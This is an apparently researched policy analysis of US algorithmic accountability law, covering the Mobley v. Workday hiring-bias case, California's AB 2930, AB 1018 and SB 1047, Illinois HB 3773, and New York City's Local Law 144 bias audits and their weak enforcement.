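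Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in July 2024, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates, whether software or a person performs it, because employers could otherwise escape the law by buying a program. But a company that sells a spreadsheet isn't liable when an employer uses it to filter out everyone over 40, she wrote, because the spreadsheet isn't involved in deciding whom to reject. She dismissed the claims that Workday had meant to discriminate and that it was an employment agency, but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

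Workday had also argued that the court should leave the question to legislators. Lin answered that Congress had already dealt with it by including agents in the definition. So a large vendor was telling a judge that existing law had a gap at about the same time that trade associations were telling California's legislators it had none. Workday's lawyers weren't speaking for CalChamber, and defendants make whatever arguments might work. But by CalChamber's description, the bill it offered to sponsor would have said only that algorithmic discrimination is discrimination. Unless the text also mentioned vendors, it would not have settled the point Workday was contesting.

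Workday has lost most of the legal arguments since. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls the argument for limiting these claims to employees weak, but two federal appeals courts have accepted it. An older applicant in Chicago or Atlanta therefore lacks a federal claim that Mobley has in San Francisco. In June Lin allowed claims under FEHA, even for applicants who live outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday builds and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* treats that ruling as a warning to any vendor based in the state. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age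 ruling immediately. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

State officials have taken the same view as CalChamber. The attorney general of Massachusetts published guidance in April 2024 telling businesses that civil rights and consumer protection laws apply to AI, and those of New Jersey and California did the same in January 2025. Such guidance doesn't bind courts, but Massachusetts has acted on it. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the state's attorney general, who alleged that it had failed to test its lending model for unfair effects. The model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which she said put Black and Hispanic borrowers at a disadvantage. Because of the settlement, no judge ruled on the theory.

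California has gone further and written the point into binding rules. Its Civil Rights Council adopted regulations under FEHA on automated decision systems in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025. They confirm that using a tool with a discriminatory effect can break the law, and they treat a vendor that performs an employer's hiring functions as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the tool's data for four years. Courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recently, and what it did about the results. Employers don't have to test a tool or tell applicants that they use one, and no court appears to have applied the rules yet.

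Opponents were right about the first part of the claim, that no new bill was needed to make biased hiring tools illegal. Regulators in several states and a federal judge have applied the old statutes to software.

### What a rejected applicant has to prove

Winning a disparate impact claim is much harder. As Lin described the test, a plaintiff must identify a specific practice, show a significant gap between groups, and show that the practice caused the gap. Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win only by showing that the employer refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

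The gap is a matter of statistics. Courts often ask how many standard deviations separate two groups' pass rates, and treat more than two or three as unlikely to be chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall pass rate. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, the result is about 6.3, which is strong evidence. If it passes 15 of 50 men and 9 of 50 women, the pass rates are the same but the result is only 1.4, which a court could attribute to chance. A plaintiff therefore usually needs the outcomes of hundreds of applicants, but a rejected woman knows only her own. She may not know that the employer used a tool, and Title VII gives her at most 300 days to complain to the EEOC.

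Most people who have brought cases discovered the problem by accident or persistence. Mobley received rejections in the middle of the night, and the iTutorGroup applicant thought to change her birth date. An applicant rejected by a polite email during business hours would have had no such clue.

Mobley's case also shows how little evidence a plaintiff may get after filing. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. She refused the plaintiffs' request for Workday's own bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also asked for applicants' records, which she ruled belong to Workday's customers, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to hand over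 reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses its own tools to hire.

The plaintiffs wanted to represent a very large group. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that they asked for class certification on 14 September, and that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024. Lin had already given preliminary approval in May 2025 to an age discrimination collective action, which people must choose to join. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's) reports that Mobley proposed a group of people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom the software had not recommended. Applicants have no way of knowing whether the software recommended them. More than 15,000 people joined the action.

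On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to decertify the collective and deny class certification. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored them. Workday may well be right, but a notice to each applicant would have settled the question years ago, and few employers had a legal duty to send one.

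Workday also argued that the plaintiffs' expert never analysed age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because employers made only about 27 million offers on those 356 million applications, so more than nine in ten applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at each kind of employer, but nobody outside has the numbers to do that. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

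### What notices and audits would add

| What the plaintiff must show | Existing law alone | With a notice | With a published audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific practice | Guess from clues such as the time of a rejection | The notice names the tool | The audit names the tool |
| A significant gap between groups | Get other applicants' records through the court | No help | Gives pass rates, for the groups it covers |
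| That the practice caused the gap | Expert analysis of scores and decisions | Some help, if it explains the tool's role | Some help, if it separates the tool's results from human choices |

AB 1018, as it stood in early July 2025, would have required deployers to tell people before a decision that they were using a tool, and to explain within five days afterwards what the tool had produced and how they had used it. If a tool affected enough people to require an outside audit, the auditor would also have had to publish a summary of the results. Applicants would have seen only that summary, because the full audit report would have gone to the attorney general on request and been exempt from public records law.

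A required audit might also be harder to withhold as privileged than Workday's tests were. Beeler relied on Workday's statements that it had tested for legal advice, not for business purposes, and had given the data to no regulator. A firm would find it harder to say the same about a test required by statute. AB 1018 would have limited this effect by letting firms give assessments to the attorney general without waiving legal privilege.

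CalChamber called the notices, opt-outs and appeals it wanted deleted "wholly unrelated" to the aim of reducing bias. But if legislators are to rely on existing law, somebody has to bring the cases, and a notice is how that person finds out they may have one, even though it doesn't make the software fairer. The opponents' better objection is that an applicant rejected by a human recruiter doesn't learn why either. Employers have never had to explain most rejections, and it is fair to ask why software should be treated more strictly.

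CalChamber offered one answer in the same letter, arguing that software's decisions can be more transparent and traceable than a person's, which makes bias easier to detect and correct. Software does keep scores, unlike a recruiter relying on hunches. But the employer and the vendor hold those scores, so traceability doesn't help an applicant who can't see them.

Lenders have a stronger case that existing law is enough. A coalition of financial groups told the Senate committee that federal credit laws already make lenders tell rejected borrowers why and offer a way to dispute inaccurate data. Mortgage lenders must also report their decisions, along with applicants' race and sex, to the government, which publishes most of the data. The Markup used those records in 2021 to show that lenders were more likely to refuse Black applicants than similar white ones, a finding that AB 1018's sponsors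 cited. Employers publish nothing comparable. Bauer-Kahan accepted part of the financial groups' argument and agreed to exempt some financial firms from the developers' duties.

In January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, which scores applicants for employers, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If the court agrees, applicants would be entitled to know about a report and dispute its errors, which would bring hiring closer to the credit model. A win for the plaintiffs would support the bills' opponents, because existing law would already contain the notice duty that the new bills propose. California's privacy rules will also require some notices from January 2027, but they don't cover most employers.

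The claim that existing law is enough has not proved accurate for hiring. Mobley's lawyers have pursued a case for nearly four years and still lack the data that would show whether the tools treated older applicants worse. The claim is at least partly accurate for mortgage lending, where notice and public data already exist.

### The federal retreat

In 2024, opponents of AB 2930 could point to the EEOC as an active federal enforcer. The agency had published guidance on testing hiring software for disparate impact and, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records, had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

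The EEOC took down its AI guidance in January 2025, after President Trump took office. On 23 April he signed an executive order directing agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. CalChamber sent its AB 1018 letter two months later and repeated the claim about existing law without discussing the change in enforcement. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that were based only on disparate impact.

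An executive order can't repeal a statute, so people whose complaints the EEOC closed could still sue, and Mobley's case continued. The EEOC brings few cases itself. It filed about 110 lawsuits in the 2024 fiscal year, when it received some 88,000 new complaints. But applicants lost the agency's power to investigate, which lets it demand an employer's hiring records before anyone files a lawsuit. Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get such records.

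The federal retreat weakens the claim much more in states with weaker laws than in California, where FEHA bans disparate impact and the state has its own enforcement agency. Mississippi has no general employment discrimination law for private employers. Texas's HB 149 forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate, but an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove that intent. A rejected applicant in either state depends mainly on the federal statutes, which the federal government has largely stopped enforcing against neutral rules with unequal effects. CalChamber's letter made a reasonable argument about California law, but the argument applies poorly to states like these.

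### The dispute over the Unruh Act

The complaint that new definitions would cause confusion is mostly about California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which guarantees equal treatment by businesses of every kind and lets people sue for at least $4,000 per violation. CalChamber pointed out that Unruh, unlike FEHA, generally requires proof of intent. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), two women argued that a landlord's rule of accepting only tenants who earned three times the rent excluded more women than men. The state Supreme Court held that an unequal effect was not enough to violate the Act. CalChamber noted exceptions for claims under federal disability law and for rare patterns so consistent that they imply intent.

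AB 1018 defined disparate impact as any "differential effect" on people who share a trait listed in the Unruh Act. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, a firm's compliance with the bill would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim under Unruh or FEHA. CalChamber feared that a firm's paperwork mistakes would be used as evidence of intentional discrimination. AB 1018 gave individuals no right to sue, but Unruh does, so the bill might have added to private lawsuits indirectly. The same provision would have helped firms that complied, because they could have shown a court their assessments. California's civil rights rules for employment already treat bias testing in much the same way.

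Bauer-Kahan amended the bill to state that the definitions were for internal compliance only and changed no existing legal standard. CalChamber replied that an assessment could still report a disparate impact where a court would find none. This was accurate because courts require a disproportionate harm, not just any difference, and a firm's own assessment could mislead it. The objection was weaker against AB 2930. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024) shows that AB 2930 defined unlawful discrimination by reference to acts that already violate Unruh, FEHA or other civil rights law. This is close to what CalChamber said it wanted.

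CalChamber's reading of Unruh also weakens its claim that existing law is enough. FEHA allows claims about unequal effects in jobs and housing, but for many other businesses the main state protection is Unruh, which by CalChamber's account rarely covers a neutral rule with an unequal effect. Suppose a chain of gyms set joining fees with a model that charged Latino customers more because of where they lived. If nobody intended that, the customers would probably have no claim under Unruh. A legislator may think that is the right rule for gyms, but it leaves out much of the discrimination that software is most likely to cause.

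### Illinois writes the claim into law

Illinois did roughly what CalChamber had offered to support in California. HB 3773, which Governor Pritzker signed in August 2024, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI that "has the effect" of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline or firing, so a worker does not have to prove intent. They also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for a protected trait. The law goes further than CalChamber's offer by requiring employers to give notice when they use AI for these decisions. It does not require audits or impact assessments, and it covers nearly every private employer in the state, however small.

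The notice duty covers "an employee", which leaves out applicants like Mobley whom software rejects. The Illinois Department of Human Rights, which writes the detailed rules, circulated a draft in late 2025 that extended the notice to applicants. Courts may have to decide whether the statute allows that.

No court appears to have ruled on the amendments in their first eleven months. This delay is normal. A worker must first file a charge with the department, which has up to a year to investigate before the worker can usually sue, and a person rejected in January 2026 has two years to file a charge. The first lawsuits under the amendments may therefore not reach a judge until 2027 or 2028. They will show whether applicants who receive a notice bring claims that others could not.

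## The claim that definitions are vague and duties unworkable

A duty to give notice, like the one in Illinois, works only if employers know which tools it covers. Opponents of algorithmic accountability bills say that loose definitions cover ordinary office software, that a right to opt out of a tool forces firms to run a second, manual process, and that there are too few auditors to do the audits. Readers can check the complaint about definitions from the text of each bill alone. The best evidence on whether the duties are workable comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023.

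### How much help from software counts

Both sides accept that a law can cover software that rejects an applicant by itself, but they disagree about software that advises a person who then decides. AB 2930, as introduced in 2024, covered tools that were "a controlling factor" in a consequential decision. A year later, AB 1018 covered tools that make or "facilitate" such a decision, including those that only assist human judgment.

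The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) called the words "facilitates" and "assist" extremely vague, saying they could cover company pages that job seekers read, CV searches, and job recommendations. It wanted the bill limited to tools that fully replace human decisions. According to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of AB 2930, a coalition of supporters that included TechEquity and the union SEIU California had the opposite worry, that firms would escape the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the software's advice. Bauer-Kahan changed "controlling factor" to "substantial factor" to leave out algorithms too minor to alter the outcome. Consumer Reports later welcomed a definition of "substantial factor" that covered tools capable of influencing a decision.

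Vagueness and breadth are different faults. "Assist" is broad, but its meaning is fairly plain. A clear definition that still covered advisory software would fix vagueness, but CalChamber asked for a narrower one.

Some companies that would have had to comply with AB 2930 thought it workable. Microsoft supported it, as did Workday, which was fighting Mobley's lawsuit at the time and called the bill's framework "strong, pragmatic, and thoughtful". Both can afford lawyers and may gain if smaller rivals cannot, so their support is weak evidence that a small firm could have complied.

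### The calendar example

In the April 2024 letter that CCIA published, Daylami asked whether a business has used a covered tool if it checks its calendar to see if it can offer someone an appointment or interview by a certain date. CalChamber asked the same question in almost the same words in a June 2025 letter about AB 1018. Both also asked about software that tells a business whether to expand or hire more staff.

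The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024) did not cover ordinary calendars. It covered only tools that used AI and were "specifically developed and marketed", or specifically modified, to make or control consequential decisions. Nobody sells an ordinary calendar for that purpose, and Daylami had set out this definition earlier in her own letter. The hiring example is a closer call, because a vendor could market software that decides how many people to hire, and the bill covered decisions about the "availability" of employment.

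AB 1018 had no marketing requirement, so the example fits it better. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1018* (2025), in its April version, covered a process that met four conditions:

- It came from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.
- It produced a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation.
- Its purpose or use was to assist or replace human discretion.
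- It materially affected people.

CalChamber gave the same definition in a footnote to its letter. A calendar that only displays free slots produces no score or recommendation, and is arguably a "compilation of data", which the bill excluded. But scheduling software that analyses data and recommends whom to see first could have met all four conditions.

There was a case for covering some scheduling software. Some clinics use programs that predict which patients will miss appointments and double-book their slots, so those patients may wait longer when they do come. The text of 28 August 2026 covered only systems that "profile" a person, by taking in personal information and producing an output that evaluates the person or predicts something about them. It would still have covered a program that predicts missed appointments, but not one that only finds free slots. The decision also had to be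 "made about a natural person", which would normally exclude advice on whether to expand.

CalChamber's other examples in 2025 included a climate model that suggests ways to cut emissions. This example was weak because a government would have to make several further decisions before the model changed anyone's electricity bill. A much better example was a factory whose cameras stop a machine when a worker is not wearing a helmet. AB 1018 treated decisions about workplace safety and access to work as employment-related, so the cameras would probably have triggered its notice and opt-out duties, and letting a worker opt out of a helmet check makes little sense. The exceptions described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, for medical emergencies and some financial firms, would not have covered the cameras.

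The complaint that the definitions covered low-risk software was therefore partly accurate for AB 1018 as it stood in mid-2025. The calendar example was wrong about AB 2930, and repeating it a year later did little to help legislators find where the new text did reach too far.

### Opting out and giving notice

Daylami objected that limiting AB 2930's opt-out to cases where it was "technically feasible" meant little, because anything is feasible with enough time and money. The complaint was fair because the bill did not define the phrase. AB 1018 went further, offering an opt-out whenever a tool made or facilitated a decision, with limited exceptions.

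Besides the cost of a manual process, CalChamber argued that opt-outs could make some tools less fair. A fraud detector that keeps learning from new cases would be trained on fewer examples from groups that opt out more often, and its results for those groups could get worse. The size of the effect would depend on how many people opted out, which can't be known because the right never took effect.

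The duty to let people appeal raised a similar problem. A coalition of financial groups told the Senate committee that appeals would require a person to assess the loan, a form of manual underwriting that mortgage lenders have not regularly used in nearly three decades. A lender would have to rebuild that skill for a small number of borrowers.

Staffing agencies made the strongest case against the notices. Their recruiters use AI to search CV databases and the open internet for people who may not be looking for a job. CalChamber argued that an agency would have to notify everyone the search might consider, including people who had never applied. That reading goes too far in one respect. The bill required notice before a decision became final, so a recruiter could have searched first and then notified the people on the shortlist. But the bill did not define a "subject" of a decision, so an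 agency could not be sure whether it owed a notice to the thousands of people the software had passed over.

Those cases matter to applicants. An applicant ranked 900th may never have her CV read by a recruiter, and she cannot tell that this happened. CalChamber suggested general notices, such as a pop-up on an agency's website. These would tell her that the agency uses AI but not how it ranked her.

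In July 2025 Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the opt-out and to accept a general notice before the decision. The last version of the bill let firms post that notice on a website or send it by automatic reply, and limited individual explanations to people who received an adverse outcome. The California Hospital Association records that an amendment of 21 August 2026 also exempted health organisations regulated by the federal health privacy law. OCBC (2026), a business council in Orange County, accepted that the amendments had substantially narrowed the bill but still opposed it as a new state-specific liability framework, an objection that better drafting could not have met.

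The forecast that firms could not run a second process for consumers who opt out cannot be tested yet. California's privacy rules, which give some consumers a right to opt out from January 2027, should provide the first evidence.

### Whether there are enough auditors

AB 1018 required developers to have an outside auditor check their evaluations. Deployers whose tools affected many people also needed an outside assessment. CalChamber's suggestion that only one company could do this work was probably wrong, but its objection to the timing was stronger. Developers had until 1 January 2027, one year after the bill would have taken effect, to evaluate every existing system, and they could not keep supplying a system whose audit was late. A shortage of auditors could have forced useful software off the market. CalChamber weakened this argument by applying the 2027 date to deployers too, although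 it acknowledged in its letter that their outside audits were not due until 2030.

CalChamber also objected that the bill set no standards for auditors and left developers liable for an auditor's mistakes. The July 2025 version partly answered this by letting officials sue auditors too. People who favoured audits had similar concerns about standards. Senate staff quoted a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, called for certifying auditors and said much work remained on standards. When New York City was writing the rules for its hiring law, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked it to clarify the audit requirements and set standards for auditors.

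Bauer-Kahan agreed to delay developers' audits until 2030 and to drop audits for deployers. This left Local Law 144 as the main American test of whether employers can comply with an audit requirement.

### What New York City requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that employers and employment agencies use to screen people for jobs or promotion in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that employers must have the tool audited for bias every year, post the latest summary on their websites, and tell candidates what the tool assesses. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

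Employers must also tell candidates how to request a different selection process, but they do not have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. New York's experience therefore does not show whether the complaint about opt-outs was accurate.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

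If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool selected 23% of women instead, the ratio would be 0.77, and the tool would fail the test.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample. An earlier draft compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), whose firm, Holistic AI, sells bias audits, argued in *Local Law 144* that neither measure reliably detects bias, because two groups can match at one point in the range and differ elsewhere. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median but the ten highest scorers are all men, the impact ratio is 1.0, indicating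 parity, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will see no women.

The law sets no passing mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would not have produced the evidence Mobley needs for his age claims.

The rules also leave auditors a lot to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it. Auditors have to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The charge of vagueness is accurate for the audit requirements.

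### How the definition became narrower

The city's statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. It excludes calculators, spreadsheets and databases, as the last version of AB 1018 did. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to define "substantially assist." Under its rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The department's first draft, in 2022, also covered using the output to "modify" a human conclusion, but the final rule does not.

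If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, a CV review 30% and an interview 30%, the law covers the tool because the score has the most weight. If the employer drops the CV review and raises the interview to 60%, the law no longer covers the tool, even though the score still counts for 40%. An employer with no fixed weights can say that something else mattered more, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

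*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the public comments on the rules as evidence that industry lobbying helped shape this definition. It reports that lobbying also helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits. In the second of the department's two rounds of comments, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as making employers account for how their tools treat "the actual population of job seekers". The final rules nevertheless allow auditors to use test data when an employer has too little data on real applicants.

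The rulemaking also delayed enforcement from April 2023 to 5 July, the starting date that DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* gives.

### How many employers published audits

Researchers found few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 in the first six months of enforcement. *Null Compliance*, which used 155 student investigators, found audits posted by only 18 of 391 employers. Gerchick and colleagues report that those 18 postings contained 13 distinct reports, and that 96% of the impact ratios in them were above 0.8. The 96% figure covers only employers that chose to publish, and an employer with a bad result has the most reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

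Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Because the city keeps no public list, they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and auditors' websites, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, had an audit among them. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software makes or guides decisions. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

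Missing data made many of the published ratios unreliable. Suppose a tool selects 150 of 500 men and 120 of 500 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, for a ratio of 0.8. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If 100 of them were men and 100 were women, and the tool selected 30 of the men and none of the women, the true rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio falls to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could violate the four-fifths rule when applicants with missing data were taken into account.

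The audits could still be done. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas.ai, built to do much of the work. They present problems with data reliability and with how the law counts demographic groups as lessons for other cities, not as reasons to abandon audits.

### The Comptroller's review and enforcement in 2026

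In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting. The firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

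The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations, though not necessarily at 17 different companies. The problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled. The comparison therefore shows that the city missed faults in the audits it read, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of non-compliance among the far larger number of employers that published nothing.

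The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

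DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. No fine or lawsuit from the city appears to have become public since then. In August a briefing by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours limited regulation, still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments in the field. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

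### Why most employers published nothing

Opponents can read this record as the failure they predicted, in which firms did not comply because they could not tell what a vague law required. The audits give this reading some support, since even companies that tried to comply made mistakes that the Comptroller's staff noticed, some of them on points that the rules leave open. Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors interviewed in 2024 said they struggled to get data and feared that so much room for interpretation would let bad actors cherry-pick results. The interviewers spoke to 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law did not clearly define a covered tool or an independent auditor.

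The same interviewers concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered themselves exempt. This explains the small number of audits better than vagueness does. An employer that is unsure whether a law covers it and fears a penalty of $1,500 a day has good reason to buy an audit or drop the tool. Meta switched off its face effects in Illinois and Texas over similar uncertainty. An employer that keeps its tool and publishes nothing probably expects either that the definition excludes it or that nobody will check. New York gave employers grounds for both beliefs, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts and does not have to report that decision.

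The claim that vague terms make AI laws unworkable was partly accurate in New York. Unclear audit rules contributed to weak audits, but the low number of audits was due more to the law's narrow definition and the lack of checks. No one has tested whether there would be enough auditors if most employers needed one.

CalChamber's proposal to cover only tools that fully replace people would have been even easier for employers to avoid than New York's rule, since having one person approve the software's choices might have been enough. California's privacy rules set conditions on human involvement to prevent this. In New York, the department has promised demonstrations and interviews that could show how much weight employers actually give their tools, but it has not promised to look for employers that published no audit and drew no complaint.

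## The claims made against frontier model bills

SB 1047, Senator Wiener's 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, used computing power and cost thresholds to define which models it covered, whereas New York City's hiring law left employers to decide whether it covered their tools. Critics said SB 1047 would jail founders, burden start-ups and force companies to shut down models they had already given away, claims that anyone can check against the bill's text. Opponents also argued that the law should punish misuse rather than regulate model-building, and that the disasters the bill addressed were speculative.

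### What the legislature passed

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included tests for the risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model's own criminal conduct; and other harms of comparable severity. The developer could not release a model that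 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer for a penalty if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders.

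Legislators rewrote much of SB 1047 in mid-August 2024, after most of the best-known letters against it had been sent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version, and Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted the bill's perjury clause in a letter of 2 August.

| Provision | Text in June and July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, no minimum cost | Same, and more than $10 million |
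| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly compliance statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury clause |
| Shutdown ability | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, with a new board |
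| Outside audit | Before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |

### The case against the bill

OpenAI mainly objected to states doing the regulating. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they are matters of national security, and that states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thinly. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision". This was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the protocols but not to anything the protocols had to contain. It accepted that states could pass narrower laws, such as on bias in hiring. California's bill on that subject, AB 2930, failed ten days after the letter.

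CalChamber's coalition also argued that the federal government was already acting. Its veto request of 6 September cited President Biden's executive order on AI (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has passed no statute in its place. Wiener had cited the Republican promise to repeal the order as one reason for a state law, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

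Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same objection in more detail in a letter posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that no standardised test could tell a developer with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill tied liability to guidance that nobody had yet written. This complaint was accurate in 2024. Even Anthropic, which supported the bill's aims, told legislators that applying its own safety policy to a product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities".

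Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed the bill. But Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose institute receives money from Google and IBM, called it "troubling" and feared it would concentrate the technology in a few large companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Google also opposed the bill, so the largest companies evidently did not expect to gain from it.

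### Whether founders could go to jail

In a letter signed by more than 130 founders, Y Combinator told legislators that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). The claim was based on the bill's perjury clause. Wiener (2024) called it a scare tactic, writing that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so a mistaken prediction about a model would not count.

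Wiener was right about Y Combinator's sentence, but Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower and better argument. An officer would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause, which is a judgment about the future. California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true the same as a known falsehood. An officer would have taken some risk by swearing that a model could not help build a weapon, but not by swearing that the company's tests had found no such ability. Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to respond by listing every conceivable danger, which would have made the statements less useful to the state.

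Other critics blurred the distinction. The National Venture Capital Association, in NVCA (2024), warned of "severe penalties, including criminal liability" without saying that the crime was lying. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, on the site of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, raised the prospect of jail but also suggested relying on expert advice to show that there was "no intent to lie", which concedes that the crime required a lie.

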